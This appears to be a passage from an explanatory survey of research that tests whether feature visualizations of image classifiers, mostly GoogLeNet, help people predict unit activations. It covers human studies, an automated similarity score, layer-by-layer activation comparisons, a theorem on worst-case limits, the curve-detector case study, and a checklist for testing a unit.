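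The optimized reference images also produced activations about ten times as high as the reference photographs did, so they may have exaggerated the pattern beyond anything in the test photographs. The researchers tried stopping the optimization once the activation matched that of the reference photographs, but the resulting images had little contrast and showed hardly anything meaningful.

### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

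In a 2021 experiment by Zimmermann and colleagues, as in the later test of MACO, participants saw two copies of a strongly activating photograph, each with a different part covered, and chose the one that activated the channel more. Both copies show the same scene, so participants had to know which part of it matters, and recognizing an object such as a baseball was not enough.

The network was again GoogLeNet. The square was 90 pixels wide, about 16% of a 224 × 224 image by area, and had the average color of the pixels it covered. One copy had the square where it lowered the activation most, and the other had it where the activation stayed highest. Each participant completed 18 such trials, with channels from nine layers.

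The researchers compared five groups of 50 online participants:

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| none | 60% |
| nine optimized images | 67% (68% in the abstract) |
| nine real photographs | 66–67% |
| five real photographs and four optimized images | 66–67% |
| nine real photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67% |

People predicted activations significantly better with any of the four kinds of reference image than without reference images, but no kind was significantly better than another. Combining real and optimized images did not help, which is evidence against the idea that the two are more informative together, at least for this task. The blurred photographs also did no better than the other kinds, which is surprising because they show where the important patch is.

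Simple rules that use no information about the channel came close to these scores. Choosing the copy whose square covered less of the main object gave 63%, as did choosing the copy whose square hid the less varied pixels. The reference images therefore added only about four points to what participants could score by following the first rule. The two first authors, who designed the experiment, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

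*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of AI models, defines the usefulness of an explanation as

P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it).

By this measure, optimized images added about 30 points and real images about 40 in the first experiment by Borowski and colleagues. In the covering task, each type added about 7. The images helped people much more with recognizing a photograph that a channel responds to than with identifying which part of the photograph it responds to.

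Real photographs lost their advantage in the covering task. One possible reason is that their advantage in the original task came partly from context, which both copies of a covered photograph share. Another is that the covering task makes differences harder to detect. The square may cover only some of the important part, or cover other things too, and participants did better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation.

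The online setting was probably not the reason. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the original task online with some of the same channels, and people again predicted activations better from real photographs than from optimized images.

When Fel and colleagues used a version of the covering task for class outputs, the 2017 recipe's pictures gave people no significant help.

### Newer and larger networks

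The first two studies, both by a group in Tübingen, used only GoogLeNet, a classifier from 2014. Newer classifiers are more accurate, and larger networks have more units, so each unit might respond to fewer unrelated things. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel used the original task to test whether such networks are easier to understand.

The study covered nine networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million weights to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Two were trained on about 400 million captioned images rather than on ImageNet's roughly one million photographs. The researchers picked 84 units at random from each network and had 30 people judge each unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed the checks on attention and reliability.

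With real reference images, scores were about 80% for every network, and most differences between networks were not significant. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of ten percentage points would matter in practice, and found no improvement that large from a bigger network or more training data. Scores were slightly lower for ConvNeXt and the vision transformers than for GoogLeNet.

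Scores were lower with optimized images for every network tested. Researchers had tuned the settings of the 2017 recipe for GoogLeNet, but this does not explain the lower scores, because Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel adjusted the number of steps and the weight of the diversity term for each unit. They used the most diversity that still let the images activate the unit at least as strongly as any photograph.

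Optimized images worked better for a ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for an ordinary one. This would make sense if the noise in optimized images is related to adversarial examples, since the optimization has fewer of those patterns to find in such a network. Real photographs were still far more helpful for this network. The researchers did not test optimized images for vision transformers, because the usual method produced no coherent pictures and an alternative added so much noise that it was close to a random search.

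Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right when the images were optimized. With real photographs, high-confidence answers were correct more often than less confident ones for almost all the networks, but with optimized images this was true for two networks at most.

### Replacing the participants with a similarity measure

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing people on all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take over 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a measure of how similar two images look, which its developers had trained to agree with human judgements.

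Let E⁺ be the strongly activating reference images and E⁻ the weakly activating ones. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a test photograph q and the images in a set E. If q⁺ is the strongly activating test photograph and q⁻ is the other, the method computes

D = [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)].

D is large if each test photograph looks more like the references on its own side. The method then turns D into a probability of choosing correctly,

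p = 1 / (1 + e^(−αD)),

where α is a constant fitted to the human scores for 5% of the units in the earlier study. The unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 trials with different photographs.

For example, suppose the strongly activating test photograph has an average similarity of 0.6 to the references on its own side and 0.3 to those on the other side. The weakly activating one has an average similarity of 0.5 to the references on its own side and 0.4 to those on the other. D is then (0.6 − 0.3) − (0.4 − 0.5) = 0.4. If α is 5, the probability is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88.

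The scores agree closely with people's scores. For individual units with real reference images, the correlation was 0.80. The researchers estimated that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82, because each unit had a limited number of human answers. They also used the score to predict how well people would do on units that people had not yet judged, picking the 42 with the highest scores and the 42 with the lowest in GoogLeNet and a ResNet50. In a new study with 236 people, participants did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, as predicted.

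This success also raises a doubt about what the task measures. DreamSim only compares how images look, yet it reproduces people's scores, so participants may also be matching images by appearance without working out what the unit responds to. Real reference images would then have an advantage because they look more like the test photographs. The agreement doesn't prove this, since people could reach the same answers in another way.

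The researchers used the automatic score to compare over 70 million units in 835 networks, using real reference images. The networks' average scores ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet had the highest. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. Much work on feature visualization uses GoogLeNet, so its examples probably make units in other classifiers seem easier to understand than they are.

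A unit can score high without detecting anything useful. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel followed a ResNet50 through 100 rounds of training. Its average score was above chance before training, apparently because many untrained units responded to color. The score rose to about 0.93 after the first round, then declined as the network became more accurate. They suggest that the network first learns detectors for colors and simple shapes, which are easy to recognize, and later replaces them with more complex ones. In a test they describe as exploratory, they also found no systematic difference between one layer's units and features from two kinds of sparse autoencoder.

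The evidence for the score is more limited for optimized images. The researchers reused the settings they had chosen for photographs and again found a strong correlation with people's answers, but they reported it only for each network's average score. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) similarly uses other measures, such as how clearly a unit's example images share a theme, and checks them against people's judgements.

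The researchers warn that a network trained to score well might learn units whose top images look alike, but it might still be unclear how the network reaches its decisions.

### The methods these studies leave out

The four studies by the Tübingen group mainly tested real photographs and optimized images made with the 2017 recipe or a tuned version of it. They did not test DeepDream, DGN-AM, PPGN or diffusion models. VITAL's user study asked people to rate and describe pictures rather than predict activations, so it doesn't provide the missing evidence.

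DeepDream would need a different task, because its pictures do not correspond to any single unit. Researchers could show participants a DeepDream image and ask which of two photographs activates the whole layer more.

People could do the original task unchanged with images from a generator, but a high score would be hard to interpret. Suppose DGN-AM draws a lawn mower on grass for a unit that responds only to the mower. If the test photograph also shows a mower on grass, the grass helps people find the right answer, even though it came from the generator. The more closely a generator follows the correlations in real photographs, the more this would raise the score.

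The covering task would be a better test of such images. If one copy of the photograph had a square covering the mower and the other had a square covering the grass, a participant who thought the grass mattered more would choose the wrong copy.

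## Checking an image against the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs

Two images can activate a unit equally strongly for different reasons. Suppose a "cat" output adds up the activations of three earlier channels, which detect paws, whiskers and a fine pixel pattern. A photograph of a cat might produce activations of 5, 5 and 0, while an optimized picture might produce 0, 0 and 10. The output is 10 for both, but the optimized picture doesn't show how the network recognizes cats in photographs.

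### Comparing activations layer by layer

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues looked for this problem in Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet). They picked 10 ImageNet classes at random and used the 2017 recipe to make 10 pictures for each class output. They chose class outputs because it is clear what these units should detect. They ran the pictures through the network, along with ImageNet validation photographs that it classified correctly, and compared the activations throughout its 138 layers and sublayers.

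They compared two images at one layer using Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each activation with its rank and correlates the two lists of ranks. If one image produces activations of (9, 4, 1) and another produces (30, 5, 2), the order is the same, so the correlation is 1.

Even two photographs of cats produce different activations, so the raw correlation means little by itself. The researchers therefore put it on a scale between two baselines:

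score = (s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different).

Here s_picture is the average correlation between optimized pictures and photographs of the same class, s_same is the average between photographs of the same class, and s_different is the average between photographs of different classes. If these averages were 0.22, 0.30 and 0.20, the score would be 0.02/0.10 = 0.2.

The score was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that pictures for a class were about as similar to photographs of that class as photographs of unrelated classes are to each other. The score rose in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

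The score might be low simply because optimized pictures are unusual images. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed the baselines with two other collections of photographs, one of which contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes. Except in the last few layers, photographs of the same class in these collections were much more similar to each other than optimized pictures were to ImageNet photographs. An ordinary change of dataset therefore does not explain the low score, but optimized pictures may differ from photographs by far more than these collections differ from ImageNet.

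The researchers conclude that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images, which goes further than their result. The correlation covers every activation in a layer, so a channel with no effect on the "cat" output counts as much as one that detects whiskers. It also compares activations position by position. Photographs of a class often share a background and layout, while an optimized picture may have no background and whiskers all over it. Some of the low similarity could come from these differences rather than from the network computing the output differently. Still, GoogLeNet's middle layers respond to parts of objects, and a picture that activated the right part detectors should have scored above zero there.

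### Pictures that do better

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) repeated the check, and ordinary optimized pictures again did poorly. Its own method starts from a photograph x₀ and maximizes

activation of the unit − λ × ‖A(x) − A(x₀)‖,

where A(x) is the list of activations that the image x produces in an early layer and λ is the weight of the penalty. The resulting pictures were more similar to photographs of the class than those photographs were to each other. When the researchers set λ to zero, the similarity fell towards that of ordinary optimized pictures.

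This success is partly a result of the method's design, which starts from a photograph and penalizes activations that differ from the photograph's. It also doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. Raising the "school bus" output for a photograph of an iguana changed the picture a lot, although the classifier had detected nothing like a school bus in the original.

VITAL has a similar advantage, since it matches activations to those of real images. Görgün and colleagues did not run the layer-by-layer check, but they ran a simpler one by feeding the class pictures back to the network. ResNet50 assigned 99.9% of VITAL's pictures to the intended class, compared with 29% of MACO's and 21% of the Fourier method's. For five dog breeds, they also mapped the activations just before the class scores. VITAL's pictures landed in the middle of each breed's photographs, while the Fourier pictures all landed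 in one place, away from every photograph.

No published study appears to have applied the layer-by-layer check to pictures from DGN-AM, PPGN or a diffusion model. Looking like a photograph does not ensure similar activations, though it might help these pictures do well. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) compared the responses of 64 neurons in InceptionV3 to real photographs and to Stable Diffusion pictures. Of these neurons, 42 responded significantly less to pictures generated from text than to photographs. For pictures that followed the structure of a photograph, the number was 53, though distortions in those pictures may be partly responsible. Tests with another classifier and another generator also found differences, but their size may depend on which classifier and generator are paired. The pictures were not optimized for a unit, so the study does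 not show how pictures such as DiG-IN's would score on the layer-by-layer check.

A high score would also not resolve the main doubt about generators. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a realistic picture of a cow on grass would pass the check even if the unit detects only grass.

### What a perfect visualization could guarantee

The same researchers also studied how well an inspector could predict a unit's activation for any other image, knowing only which images activate the unit most and least, and what those two activations are. Guessing the midpoint between the two activations is never wrong by more than half the range between them. The researchers prove that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller maximum error.

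Very different units can have the same minimally and maximally activating images. For example, two units might both respond to a single pixel, with an activation of 0 for black and 1 for white. At mid-gray, the first unit's activation is 0.01 and the second's is 0.99. An inspector who sees only the black and white images cannot tell whether a unit's activation at mid-gray is closer to its minimum or its maximum.

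Knowing more about the unit helps only if the unit is extremely simple:

| What the inspector knows about the unit | Is a good prediction guaranteed? |
|---|---|
| It belongs to a trained neural network | no |
| It is made of linear pieces | no |
| Its activation never falls as the inputs rise | no |
| It is linear, with several inputs | no, except in special cases |
| Its activation changes slowly, up to a known limit | only whether the activation is nearer the maximum or the minimum, and only if the limit is small |
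| It is linear, with one input | yes |
| Its activation is constant | yes |

Even a linear unit's best image may not show how the unit responds to other images. The four-pixel unit has weights (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5), so if pixels must stay between 0 and 1, its best image is (1, 0, 1, 0), with an activation of 1. A unit with weights (0.9, −0.9, 0.1, −0.1) has the same best and worst images, with the same activations. But on the image (1, 0, 0, 1), the first unit's activation is 0 and the second's is 0.8. For linear units only, replacing the pixel limits with a penalty on squared pixel values could reveal the difference, because the best image would then be proportional to the weights.

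Real classifiers do not meet the theorem's conditions for a guarantee. A network that adds up weighted inputs and replaces negative sums with zero is made of many linear pieces. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples come closest, since their activations tend to change less when an image changes slightly. This fits the finding that optimized images helped people more with such a network, but it does not show that the activations change slowly enough for the theorem to apply.

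However, the theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that a misleading counterpart exists for almost every unit, but Geirhos and colleagues leave open whether training often produces one. People predict activations from optimized images better than chance, so many real units must be less misleading than the worst case. Tentative evidence also suggests that more linear units are easier to interpret. Among 84 GoogLeNet units, people did better on those whose gradient changed direction less at the start of the optimization (a correlation of −0.36 between the angle of change and the score), but a second measure of linearity showed no such relationship.

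The theorem can be extended to the photographs that activate a unit most, since two units can have the same top photographs but respond differently to the rest. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead, with little or no change in how it handles photographs. They recommend using feature visualization to explore a network rather than to confirm what it does.

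### Testing a curve detector

A picture of what a channel detects can be treated as a hypothesis and tested on other images. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) did this for ten channels in block 3b of Inception V1, focusing on channel 379.

The optimized picture showed a curve at a particular angle, with contrasting colors on either side and short lines perpendicular to it. The researchers got curves every time, even with a diversity term. This is good evidence that no other pattern activates the channel about as strongly, but it does not rule out a pattern that activates it only weakly.

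They next sampled photographs across the whole range of activations, measured before the network replaces negative values with zero. The average activation was about −200, and the channel was active for only 11% of them. The strongest activations came from curves like the one in the optimized picture, and weaker ones from curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle. Near zero, most images had straight lines or no arcs. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred angle. So the channel rarely, if ever, switches to an unrelated pattern at moderate activations.

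Cammarata also labelled more than 800 images as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or unrelated images, without seeing the activations. The labels matched different parts of the activation range well, but some images activated the channel even though he had not noticed a curve in them. The researchers traced the activations back to the previous block and concluded that many of these images contained subtle curves. This is plausible, but Cammarata knew the hypothesis when he labelled the images, and the researchers reinterpreted the images after the labels had failed to fit.

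Strong activations are rare, so the researchers also measured how much each part of the activation range contributes to the channel's average output. For example, an activation of 500 in 0.1% of cases contributes 0.5, while an activation of 50 in 5% of cases contributes 2.5. By this measure, images labelled as curves or imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the output. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the other 45% to labelling errors and noisy images. That is a large share to attribute to error and noise, and it is the weakest part of their case that the channel has no other function.

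Many of the photographs that most strongly activated the channel showed clocks, so it might have been detecting clocks. The researchers tested this with simple drawings of curves, which contain no clock, and measured the activation for each combination of angle and curvature. The drawings that activated the channel most had nearly the same angle and curvature as the optimized picture, with activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. Changing the color or filling in the shape made little difference. The channel can therefore activate strongly without a clock or the colors in its optimized picture.

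The drawings could also show, unlike the picture, that the channel responds to a wide range of curvatures and somewhat to straight edges, but that a barely visible change in a curve can shift its activation by several standard deviations.

A channel that responds to straight edges might respond to any shape with a line at the right angle. To test for this, the researchers drew corners made of two straight lines, then gradually rounded them. The corners activated the channel most when they best approximated its preferred curve, and the activation rose as they became rounder. The channel therefore responds to both corners and curves, but more strongly to curves.

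Drawings alone can also mislead. Channel 406 in the next block, 4a, seemed to detect upward curves, with puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the rims of cups and pans seen from an angle.

Later work supports the main finding and corrects a detail. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes artificial curve detectors, built by setting the weights by hand, that responded to drawn curves similarly to the real ones. Cammarata and colleagues had said that the ten channels together cover every angle, though they noted some gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used the same kind of drawings and found additional curve-detecting features in those gaps. These features did not correspond to single neurons.

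### Checking one unit

Cammarata and colleagues expected their study to take a week, but it took months, even though curves are unusually easy to draw. An inspector can still apply the same approach to another unit on a smaller scale. The example below uses channel 6 of mixed4a, where the high-activation photographs suggest baseballs but the optimized picture suggests stripes.

1. **Write down the competing explanations.** Include an image on which they disagree. A striped shirt should activate a stripe detector but not a baseball detector.
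2. **Repeat the optimization.** Use several random starts and a diversity term. Make pictures for a few unrelated units with the same settings, and be suspicious of any detail that appears in those as well.
3. **Sample photographs from the whole activation range.** Include images with negative values. Ask someone who does not know the explanations to label the photographs without seeing the activations.
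4. **Find out which activations matter most.** Multiply the average activation in each part of the range by how often it occurs. An explanation that fits only the top 30 photographs may account for very little of the unit's output.
5. **Separate the pattern from its context.** Test a striped ball, a plain ball, a striped shirt and a plain shirt. If the activations are 8, 1, 7 and 0, stripes add 7 and the ball adds only 1.
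6. **Vary the pattern and try near misses.** Change the width and angle of the stripes, then try dots and checkerboards. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* used drawn textures in this way, and *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network* tested AlexNet units with 362 drawn shapes. If the pattern is too complex to draw, edit photographs or search for real examples.
7. **Compare the activations in earlier layers.** Use photographs that strongly activate the unit as one baseline and unrelated photographs as the other. If the optimized picture is no closer to the first group than unrelated photographs are, give more weight to the results from photographs.
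8. **Predict the activations for new photographs.** Choose them from the whole range and write down the predictions before running the network. If the predictions fail, revise the explanation and test it on another set.
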